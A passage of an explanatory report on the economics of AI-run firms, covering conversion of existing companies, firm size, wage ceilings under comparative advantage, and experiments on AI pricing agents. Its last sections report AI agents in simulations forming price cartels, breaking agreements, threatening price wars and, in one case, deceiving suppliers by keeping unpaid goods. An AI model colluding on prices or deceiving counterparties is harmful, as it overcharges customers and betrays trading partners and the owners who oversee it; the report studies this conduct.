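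Many forecasts combine the two routes, but they are hard to check. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a plausible ai economic scenario*, describes a future with 10 to 20 dominant firms in each major region. Some are new, like the driverless-taxi company Waymo, and others are converted, like the health provider Kaiser Permanente. A typical firm might employ a couple of hundred people. The post is speculation, though this mixture seems more plausible than start-ups alone.

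When an AI-run newcomer drives out an old firm, the old firm's shareholders lose their investment and its staff lose their jobs. If the old firm converts to AI management instead, its staff may still lose their jobs, but its shareholders keep their claim on the profits and the state still knows whom to tax. Conversion is harder to notice, though, because it would not appear in statistics on bankruptcies and new companies, and customers might not see it either. It may also be hard to undo. A company that dismissed its managers five years ago cannot easily take decisions back from its AI agents, especially if, to keep up with competitors, its board has stopped reviewing them.

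### What slows them down

Physical assets hold back newcomers most. An AI-run haulage firm that starts with 10 lorries and grows by 60% a year needs about 1,100 after 10 years, and better management does not make lorries much cheaper. An existing haulier already has the lorries and can change the software that dispatches them. Licences have a similar effect. *The Headless Firm* lists finance and healthcare as industries where the burden of compliance keeps very small firms out, but it does not measure that burden. A new AI-run bank has to persuade a regulator to grant it the licence that an existing bank keeps when it switches to AI management.

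Customers' trust probably favours conversion too, because a converted company keeps its familiar name. Shahidi and colleagues expect transparency and trust to shape how quickly people adopt AI agents, but they give no data on how many customers would avoid an AI-run firm. Many of Luna's job applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI, so some customers of a converted company might never learn that an AI runs it and so have no chance to object.

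Liability slows both routes because somebody has to answer for the work. *Redrawing the AI Map* criticises the usual comparison between doing a task in-house and buying it in for leaving out who will defend the result. An AI-run accountancy firm might prepare a company's accounts for a tenth of the normal fee, but if the tax office rejects them, the client will want a firm with money and a reputation to lose. An established accountancy firm has both, so it risks more by letting agents work unsupervised.

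Patel thinks compute would be the only remaining limit on the supply of talent. If thousands of firms each try to make a million copies of their best manager in the same year, they will bid up the price of chips and electricity, and the copies will no longer cost pennies. In Firooz and colleagues' model, which has a fixed supply of energy, the prices of AI, data and energy all rise when AI becomes easier for firms to adopt.

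Most AI-run firms would also depend on a model supplier. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that train their own foundation models, the large general models that agents run on, from companies that adapt someone else's. Companies that adapt a model have much lower fixed costs, but their supplier can change its prices, cut off access or launch a competing service. Renting a model also gives a firm no advantage over rivals that rent the same one. Patel thinks firms would then compete on what their rivals cannot copy, such as the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software.

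### Larger firms or smaller ones

Cheaper transactions could leave firms larger or smaller, because AI may also cut the cost of organising work inside a firm, which is the other cost in Coase's theory. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of the work that makes markets costly to use. They predict large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not predict whether firms will make more or buy more.

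*The Headless Firm* argues that firms could become smaller if suppliers connected their systems through one shared standard. If every supplier connects directly to all the others, 20 suppliers need 190 links and 40 need 780, and someone has to maintain them. With a shared standard, 20 suppliers need 20 links and 40 need 40. Work that once had to stay inside one company could then go to many small specialists, particularly in fields where knowledge changes too fast for one firm to keep up.

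The argument depends on the cost of checking the work. With ten specialists on one task, somebody still has to make sure their pieces fit together and work out who is to blame when they don't. If that cost rises faster than the number of specialists, the large firm regains its advantage. Earlier attempts to split business software into independent services had this problem, and new coordination costs often cancelled out the savings. *The Headless Firm* argues that language models can now do much of the connecting, but it does not measure whether they do. Its two authors founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure.

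Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to make firms larger by moving local knowledge to headquarters. In their example, the manager of one café in a chain knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. While only she knows this, the café is worth little without her, so she should own it, because ownership gives her the best reason to keep learning. Her advantage disappears once AI can extract that knowledge from sales records and pass it to headquarters.

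What is left is a trade-off between coordination and independence. In the model, headquarters should own the cafés whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more the manager's effort yields when headquarters directs all the cafés together, and α is the fraction of its value that she could achieve on her own. If she could achieve 20% alone, central ownership is certainly better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. (Central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment matters a lot.)

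Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, reverses the example. Much of a franchise's hard-won knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local café follows a manual. If AI can extract knowledge, the café owner could gain headquarters' skills and leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it.

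Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, like Goldfarb, assume that AI makes knowledge easier to move, but they disagree with him about who ends up with it. A chain can record every sale in its cafés, but a café owner has no similar way to see what happens at headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore have the better case when the valuable knowledge is in private data. Goldfarb's case is better when it is a general skill, such as forecasting demand, that anyone can rent from an AI company, though he says his outcome requires wide access to AI and several competing models.

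### What happens to concentration

Firm size and market concentration are related but different. A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of its sales. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can be huge because it operates in many industries, without dominating any of them.

Firooz and colleagues predict that concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads. Adopting AI has a fixed cost in their model, so the most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, they use more of it and take sales from other firms. Later it becomes cheap enough for smaller firms, which win back some of those sales. Concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The Census figure is about 18%, so they conclude that concentration should fall from here.

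Their data fit this pattern loosely. They measured AI use by the share of a company's job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, an industry where that share rose by one standard deviation more than elsewhere also saw its top firm's share of sales rise by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 the link was close to zero. These are correlations, and the disappearance of the link is weaker evidence for the pattern than a reversal would be. Adoption in the calibrated model is 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, so the model does not place it clearly on either side.

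Lower concentration might not reduce profit margins. In the model, if firms adopt AI because it is getting cheaper, the average markup (the amount by which prices exceed costs) keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall, because firms keep part of what they save on costs. Markups and AI use rose together in both periods of the data.

The model is more useful for studying the conversion of existing firms than the entry of new ones, though it covers neither completely. The number of firms producing goods is fixed, so the "new adopters" are existing firms that start to use AI, and no start-up can replace an existing firm. People still work in all the firms. The model also compares settled states of the economy without including the time it takes to move between them, so it can't be used to check the 8 or 34 years in the example above.

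It also assumes that new AI suppliers can enter the market whenever there is a profit to be made. If they could not, falling concentration among ordinary firms might be only weak evidence of competition. A thousand independent AI-run shops would look like a competitive market in the sales figures even if they all rented their managers from one supplier, which could raise all their costs, or close them, on the same day.

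## Could people still earn a living by trading with AI-run firms?

People could keep selling their work to AI-run firms even if AI did every job better, but the pay might not cover food and rent. The theory of comparative advantage explains why trade between unequal partners can benefit both, but it does not guarantee that the weaker partner will earn enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

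Suppose a person can produce 1 unit of care or 1 unit of code in an hour, while an AI agent can produce 2 units of care or 100 units of code with an hour of compute. The AI is better at both. But to make a unit of care, the AI-run firm gives up 50 units of code, and the person gives up only 1. If they trade at 10 units of code for a unit of care, the person gets 10 units of code for an hour's work instead of 1, and the firm gets care for a fifth of the code it would give up to make it. Both gain at any rate between 1 and 50 units of code per unit of care.

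Now suppose an hour of compute costs $0.50. The firm can then produce a unit of care for $0.25, so it will not pay a person more than that. Someone who produces one unit an hour can earn at most $0.25 an hour from care, or $2 in an eight-hour day. She would earn half a cent an hour writing code, so care is still 50 times better for her, as the theory predicts, but she cannot live on $2 a day.

The general rule is

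highest wage = price of an hour of compute × (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour of compute)

for whichever task makes the ratio largest. In the example that is care, with a ratio of one half. If the AI becomes twice as good at care, the ceiling drops to $0.125. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains a similar rule, in which the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI while the economy is switching from one to the other.

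A wage of $0.25 need not mean poverty, because AI also makes goods cheaper. That wage buys 50 units of code, whereas an hour's work produced only one before AI, and it still buys a unit of care. Somebody who needed only care and code would be better off than before. But she could be worse off if she also has to pay for things that AI does not make cheaper, such as the land under her home. The economists Pascual Restrepo and Anton Korinek reach different conclusions about wages largely because they treat such resources differently.

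### Wages when compute can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages end up if computers can do all valuable work. (He teaches at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output.

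Restrepo explains why AI-run firms would make care as well as code. If only people provided care, code would grow with the supply of compute while the number of people would limit care, and an economy that needed both would run short of care. Once AI-run firms make care, its price settles at their own cost, 50 units of code. Even at that price, the best she could hope for, the person earns only $0.25 an hour. The firm gains nothing from the trade at that price and would be barely affected if she stopped working.

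Restrepo calls work like this, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, bottleneck work. His examples include food, energy and logistics. AI eventually takes part in all of it. People may keep some "supplementary" work to themselves, such as crafts or hospitality, but their pay there cannot exceed the cost of automating it. If all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with

output = A × (Q + H)

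where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers' share of income is then H ÷ (Q + H). It is 50% when compute equals human work, 10% when there is nine times as much compute, and 1% when there is 99 times as much.

Computers could take a while to overtake human workers in total computing power. Restrepo estimates that all of today's computers together perform about 10²¹ calculations per second, and that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, the brains of 5 billion workers perform 5 × 10²⁵, or 50,000 times as many as the computers. Compute would have to double nearly 16 times just to catch up. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do most jobs with less computation than a brain uses, as it already can with arithmetic.

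Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. In Restrepo's model, total wages never drop below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more than the market was paying them.

This argument is about workers as a group, so individuals can still lose. While AI can do only some of a worker's tasks, she can move to the others, and her scarce skill earns a premium. If a sudden advance automates her last task, the premium disappears and her pay falls at once to the compute ceiling. The zone without AI would also need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for them, although he expects AI to expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, but this would be little help to tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it.

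*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people could keep doing some physical bottleneck work for a long time, and that labour would keep a positive share of income. The argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking things up, often take a machine enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics takes rather little. But Restrepo already allows the compute required to differ from task to task. High requirements delay his result, but only infinite requirements or a limit on compute would overturn it, and either would mean dropping one of his two assumptions.

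### Machines as a second population

Korinek focuses on the resources that Restrepo mostly leaves out. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) treats people and machines as two populations that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. People need food and machines need electricity, and both depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek 2019) also applies the framework to corporations, which absorb resources and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have only limited control. An AI-run firm that reinvested all its profits would fit this description well.

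In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed resource, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. If people own the land, machines multiply until one more would earn only its own upkeep. People do the same work as machines, so the human wage falls to what it costs to maintain enough machines to replace one person. This is the wage ceiling again, with upkeep in place of the price of compute.

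For example, suppose land receives half of output. Without machines, people just get by, with half their income from wages and half from land. Then machines arrive that produce 20 times as much per unit of upkeep as a person does. If the human population stays the same size, wages fall from 50% to 5% of what a person needs, while total land rent rises to five times what the population needs. If people share the land equally, they live very well, but anyone who owns no land cannot survive on wages.

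Korinek shows that if machines keep getting more productive, the human wage and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- People own everything, including the machines, which get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- Machines need some good that only human labour can help produce.

The second condition already looks doubtful, since data centres use land and a great deal of electricity. The third holds for now because people build and repair the machines.

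*AI and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) describes a slow decline. At first people benefit, because machines mostly compete for things people hardly use, such as silicon. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy. People would not necessarily starve, but couples might decide, one by one, that they could not afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that following the scenario to its end takes "a certain suspension of disbelief".

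They also find that if capital and every other input except labour can expand freely, wages may not fall at all, much as in Restrepo's model. So the disagreement is about how much of people's spending goes on things whose supply cannot grow. If a household spends 30% of its budget on land and energy, and their prices rise tenfold, its cost of living triples even if everything else becomes free.

Korinek's 2019 slides compare people with horses, which lived in symbiosis with humans for centuries until the tractor made them useless on farms. A horse may well have kept a comparative advantage over a tractor in some task, but this didn't help once its work was worth less than its feed. Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning land and voting.

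### Does trade stop altogether?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people might not trade with much stronger AI agents. In their model, a fixed sum of money circulates among several agents, each of which may be a person, an AI or a whole group. Each agent spends fixed proportions of its money on its own products and on everyone else's. A dollar spent with a given seller always yields the same amount of utility. Agents care about their average utility over the very long run, so they must consider whether the money they spend will come back to them.

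With two agents, trade happens only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. Suppose B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money. If A instead spends everything on B's products, it holds half the money on average, so each dollar has to yield at least twice as much utility.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. They assume that either AI gives any buyer more utility per dollar than either person does. An AI therefore never buys from a person, because it would do better to buy from itself and keep the money. Any money people spent on AI products would never return to them, and they would eventually run out. So in equilibrium, people buy only from each other, and the AI agents contribute nothing to their welfare.

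This follows from the assumptions, as long as people get at least some utility from their own products. The abstract claims it only for "some equilibria", while the introduction claims it for any equilibrium, and the proof supports the introduction's claim for this case. But the set-up leaves no room for comparative advantage, because a person cannot attract buyers by cutting her price if utility per dollar is fixed.

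In the earlier example, an AI-run firm can make 4 units of care for a dollar. A person who charges $1 a unit offers only 1, so the firm doesn't buy from her. If she lowered her price to $0.10, she would offer 10 units for a dollar and the firm would buy. The model rules this out by assuming that powerful sellers always give more per dollar, and by treating everything an agent sells as one product, which removes the difference between care and code. An agent in the model also gets back every dollar it spends on itself, so making its own care does not use up compute it needs for other work. Cai and colleagues leave different types of products to later work.

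Fixed prices are more realistic than they sound, though, because people cannot work for long for less than their living costs, and minimum-wage laws may forbid it. If nobody can accept less than $5 an hour, a firm that can provide care for $0.25 will never hire anyone, and trade between people and AI-run firms stops much as Cai and colleagues describe. Even then, their model does not show that AI makes people poorer, because the two people in it keep trading with each other as though the AI agents did not exist. They would become poorer only if, as in Korinek's model, they also had to outbid machines for land.

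### When compute is scarce

The ceiling on wages rises with the price of compute. If chips were so scarce that an hour of compute cost $50 instead of $0.50, the person in the example could earn up to $25 an hour from care. Benzell and Fradkin compare people to ants when discussing this hope in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Even if people were to AI as ants are to people, an AI might pay people for their work because it would have better uses for its own time. They suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea.

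Expensive compute raises the ceiling on what people can earn, but how much this helps them depends on why compute is expensive. A shortage of chip factories doesn't make food or housing more expensive, while a shortage of electricity also raises people's heating bills. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls as the supply grows but never reaches zero.

Comparing one person with one AI may also understate what people are worth in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models an economy that includes specialist coders and writers. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's weaker skill limits its productivity, so either specialist alone has a productivity score of 1.8, while a balanced team scores 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would be more productive than any individual but less productive than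 the team.

Wages in this economy still fall a long way as AI improves. Imas and colleagues measure wages as a multiple of the cost of running one AI copy, and assume that anyone can get 0.25 times that cost by not working.

| Stage of AI | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks, but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

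In the last row, everyone still has a job, but a specialist's wage has fallen by about 91%. Living standards would fall less than wages because AI also makes goods cheaper. Imas and colleagues stress that these are model results, not forecasts.

The outcome changes when people can get more outside work or need more to live. In another version, Imas and colleagues raise the lowest wage people will accept from 0.25 to 1 and let AI agents gradually get better at working together. Once firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than human ones at that wage, the number of employed coders and writers drops suddenly from twelve to zero, even though the AI improved smoothly.

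People's skill at working together can also protect them for a time. Imas and colleagues give an example in which AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so task skills alone would support a wage of 0.5 when compute costs 1. People will not work for less than 0.6, but they coordinate better than the AI, which initially adds about 0.14 to the wage they can earn and keeps them in work. By the paper's formula, that bonus falls below 0.1 once AI has closed roughly half the coordination gap, and firms then employ nobody.

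### Things that people want from people

Some work may have value because a person does it, but Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs. He thinks that enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked that touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding speech or a chess match, which people enjoy partly because of who is taking part. Compute cannot turn an AI's performance into a human one, so the ceiling on wages would not apply to such work.

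Pay for such work depends on how much buyers spend and how many people are selling. Suppose buyers with a total income of $100 billion a year spend 10% of it on human-made goods. That supports 200,000 sellers at $50,000 each. If people who have lost other jobs join the market and bring the number of sellers to 10 million, each gets $1,000. If the buyers' income then grows tenfold and they still spend 10% of it on these goods, each seller gets $10,000.

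Labour's share of income would therefore stay above zero if people kept spending the same fraction of a growing income on human-made goods. None of the models here measures whether people would do so. The buyers who prefer human-made goods are also mainly people. An AI-run firm that needed its accounts checked would presumably take the cheapest reliable offer. So a large market for human-made goods requires many people to have money from other sources.

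*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people's comparative advantage will narrow to two shrinking areas, physical work and work whose results are hard to measure. It calls even these areas "precarious" because AI is also getting better at measurement.

### Income from capital

Besides wages, the most obvious source of income is ownership. If wages fall because AI-run firms are more productive, profits and rents rise and go to the people who own the firms, the chips or the land. But a worker on $40,000 a year would need $800,000 invested at 5% to replace her pay, and few workers have that much. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the returns.

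Korinek and Stiglitz would tax land and other resources in fixed supply. A tax on wages or new factories discourages people from working or building, but a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. The government could therefore take part of the rising rent and give it to workers without reducing output.

Korinek and Stiglitz also worry that people would sell what they own. AI agents may be more patient than people and earn more from the same land, so they could offer prices that human owners would find hard to refuse. A family that sold its land for $1 million and spent the money over 20 years would leave its grandchildren with nothing but their wages. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit what people can sell to AI entities, creating a kind of human "reservation". All of this assumes that AI-run firms respect people's property rights.

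### Who buys the goods when wages fall?

A collapse in wages would not by itself reduce the total income available to buy what AI-run firms sell, because the money firms stop paying in wages becomes profit. If a firm sells $100 of goods and its wage bill falls from $60 to $20, its profit rises from $40 to $80, and total income is still $100. Korinek and Stiglitz prove more generally that when an economy adds a unit of machine labour, the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses, and total output grows as well.

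Demand can still fall for a time. Suppose the workers would have spent the whole $40 they lost, while the owners spend $15 of it and save $25. If other firms borrow the $25 to build data centres, total spending stays the same. If nobody borrows it, sales drop by $25, firms cut production, and a recession may follow. Governments can respond by spending more, and central banks by lowering interest rates. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend keeping demand high in any case, because low unemployment gives workers more bargaining power.

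In the long run, AI-run firms do not have to sell to people. Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". In his model, machines can produce solely for other machines, and AI-run firms could likewise sell one another chips, electricity and repairs. A company that sold transformers to data centres might have its best year even if supermarkets were closing because their customers had lost their wages. Korinek's 2019 slides put human consumption at 68% of US GDP in 2018 and investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, at 18%. Most of that investment presumably went into making things for people in the end, but nothing in his model requires this to continue.

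## Do AI agents compete or collude when they trade?

AI agents sometimes compete and sometimes collude. In experiments where two agents repeatedly set prices, they often keep prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to. Adding sellers tends to end this, as do small changes in what the agents can see or how often they update their prices.

Markets serve buyers only if sellers compete for them. If a shop charges $5 for a sandwich that costs $3 to make, a rival can charge $4 and take its customers. If no rival does, the savings from AI management go to the firms' owners rather than to buyers. Competition authorities deal with this mainly by looking for agreements between people, such as emails in which two managers fix a price. Two AI pricing agents might keep prices high without sending any emails or their owners knowing.

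### Why high prices can last without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a market with two sellers whose products cost $1 each to make. If both sellers cared only about the current round, they would charge the competitive price of about $1.47 and earn about $22 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 from each.

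Suppose both sellers charge $1.92. Under the paper's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to $1.66 would earn about $41 that round, a gain of about $7. But if the rival responded and both ended up at $1.47, each would earn about $11 less per round than at $1.92, so a single round at $1.47 would cost the first seller more than it had gained from the cut.

If the price war would never end, a seller does best to keep its price high whenever

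δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

where δ is what a dollar earned next round is worth today, D is the profit from cutting the price, C is the profit at the high price and N is the profit at the competitive price. Here the threshold is about 0.39. A shop that changes its prices daily passes easily, since a dollar tomorrow is worth almost a dollar today.

The same reasoning also allows low prices to last. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory shows which outcomes sellers could sustain but does not predict which one a given pair of programs will reach. Experiments are needed to find that out.

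### How a program learns to keep prices high

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), who used a simple method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it could charge in every situation, such as "we both charged $1.92 last time". It learns in a loop:

1. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one.
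2. It observes the profit and the rival's price.
3. It updates the estimate for the price it chose: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation), where α sets how fast it learns.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times, with fewer and fewer random tries.

The last term in step 3 makes collusion possible. A price cut earns a good profit at once, but if the rival tends to respond with a low price, the cut leads to a situation where every estimate is low. After enough repetitions, the estimate for cutting the price falls below the estimate for leaving it alone. According to Fish and colleagues, the programs in this experiment ended up punishing a price cut with several rounds of low prices, then gradually raising them again.

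Another explanation is that the programs experiment too little. A program might try $1.60 a few times while its rival happens to charge $1.50, record a poor result and never try $1.60 again. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin in which forcing programs to experiment more pushed prices towards the competitive level. They also cite a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive trades that would have been profitable.

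Whether a newcomer would profit from undercutting the existing programs depends on which explanation is right. If the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts, even a very clever newcomer may do best to charge high prices too. If they keep prices high because they never learned that cuts are profitable, a newcomer with a better program can undercut them and take their customers.

Many learning programs do not collude. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive level. But programs that learned only from their own profits were slow. Markets made up entirely of them typically took about 600,000 rounds, or 68 years if prices changed once an hour. Few firms could wait that long for a program to learn either to compete or to collude,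 which is one reason to doubt that we can learn much about real shops from these experiments.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it, according to the summary in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

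That pattern suggests weaker competition. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from it even when its neighbour still set prices by hand. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from other stations in other ways. We also can't tell from high margins alone whether the software had learned to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues also cite a finding by Adams and colleagues that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but lower costs could explain that just as well.

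### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need the long training period because they already contain a good deal of knowledge about business. Fish and colleagues gave each of two sellers a pricing agent that ran on GPT-4. In every round, each agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

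Over 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level of $1.47. The wording of the instructions affected how far above. One version, which repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, led to profits close to a monopolist's. Another, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

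Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided price cuts. They reset the experiment to an earlier round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. So fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, is part of why the agents avoided price cuts, but the effect is too small to explain all of it.

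The result still held after two years of progress in AI, when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive price. Average profit was a little less than halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Keppo and colleagues found the same 22% with two copies of an open model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made the market more like a real one, where sellers differ and there may be more than two.

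| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents with long-run goals | 22% |
| Two agents, one of which cares only about current profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one of which has less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
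| Five identical agents | 3% |

Five copies of the same model failed to sustain collusion, so sharing a model does not guarantee it. Different models can still collude. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed.

Bichler and colleagues show that the technical design of pricing agents can determine whether prices stay high. In their winner-takes-all market, agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each price. When two agents of this second kind competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. An owner might well choose the second design just because it costs less to run, as it calls the model less often.

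Some markets with agents of different designs settled into a cycle. One agent kept its price high while the other priced just below it and took most of the customers. Occasionally, the first agent cut its price to win some sales. Prices changed constantly, as they would between real rivals, but could stay above cost for both sellers. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions would miss this pattern.

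Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In the 2024 paper *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, language-model agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to make, and they divided the market between them.

### Vending machines that send emails

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation in which several agents run competing machines, the agents can write to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

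Vending Times (2026) reports on a summer 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring vending machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. Inc. Russia adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

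Undercutting the cartel by a cent did little for customers. If three sellers share the market at $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller that drops to $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle on all of them, so it nearly triples its profit while its customers save a cent. After Opus matched the new price, customers were still paying 64 cents a bottle more than the drinks cost the sellers. Customers gain much from a broken cartel only if sellers keep undercutting each other.

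Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices at levels it chose, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Whether AI agents collude varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in September among the three models it names, though all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for.

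The September result is encouraging, but it comes from only four games. A group of three models that colluded in half of its games would still have about a 6% chance of not colluding in any of four. The models in the summer test also knew they were in a simulation, and the management they could complain to never intervened. If an agent expected a fine, it might behave better, or it might only hide its misconduct better.

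An informal forum study, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, put three buyers and three sellers in an auction with a chat channel. All the models it tested used the channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices.

Cartels that agents arrange in plain English are probably the easiest kind to prosecute, since the messages are evidence. Agents that collude without exchanging messages are harder to deal with. Klein, an economist quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned in 2020 that businesses may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* adds that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the usual sense to an AI agent. Asking the agent does not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no.

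### Markets where agents look for work

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance market in which agents bid for jobs, build a reputation and can skip a round to train. The most successful of the eight language models tested, GPT-OSS-120B, won by bidding low. Its average winning bid was 55% of the client's budget, and 93% of its bids succeeded.

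When the platform published the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut one another and prices kept falling. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, by contrast, collusion weakened when one agent had less data on its rival's prices. The number of sellers probably explains the difference. With only two, each can see who cut the price and respond, but when there are many, bidders mostly use a published price as the one to undercut. The lower prices had a drawback, though, because the agents also trained less.

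In the freelance market, the problem is instead that a few agents could take most of the work. A plumber with excellent reviews is soon fully booked, so some customers go to the second-best plumber, but an AI agent can run many copies of itself and accept every job. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount of work and close to 1 if one agent gets nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. The agents in this test acted at random, so the inequality came from the market's rules rather than the agents' strategies.

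In the pricing and freelance experiments, researchers assigned the agents their roles. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) left the roles open to see whether agents would start trading on their own. Six identical agents began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for every call to the model, and dropped out at zero. Each day they could earn more by solving three computer-security puzzles. In a trial without puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but gave one another nothing. In 12 trials with puzzles, they made 86 transfers, many of which kept the recipient in the experiment for another day.

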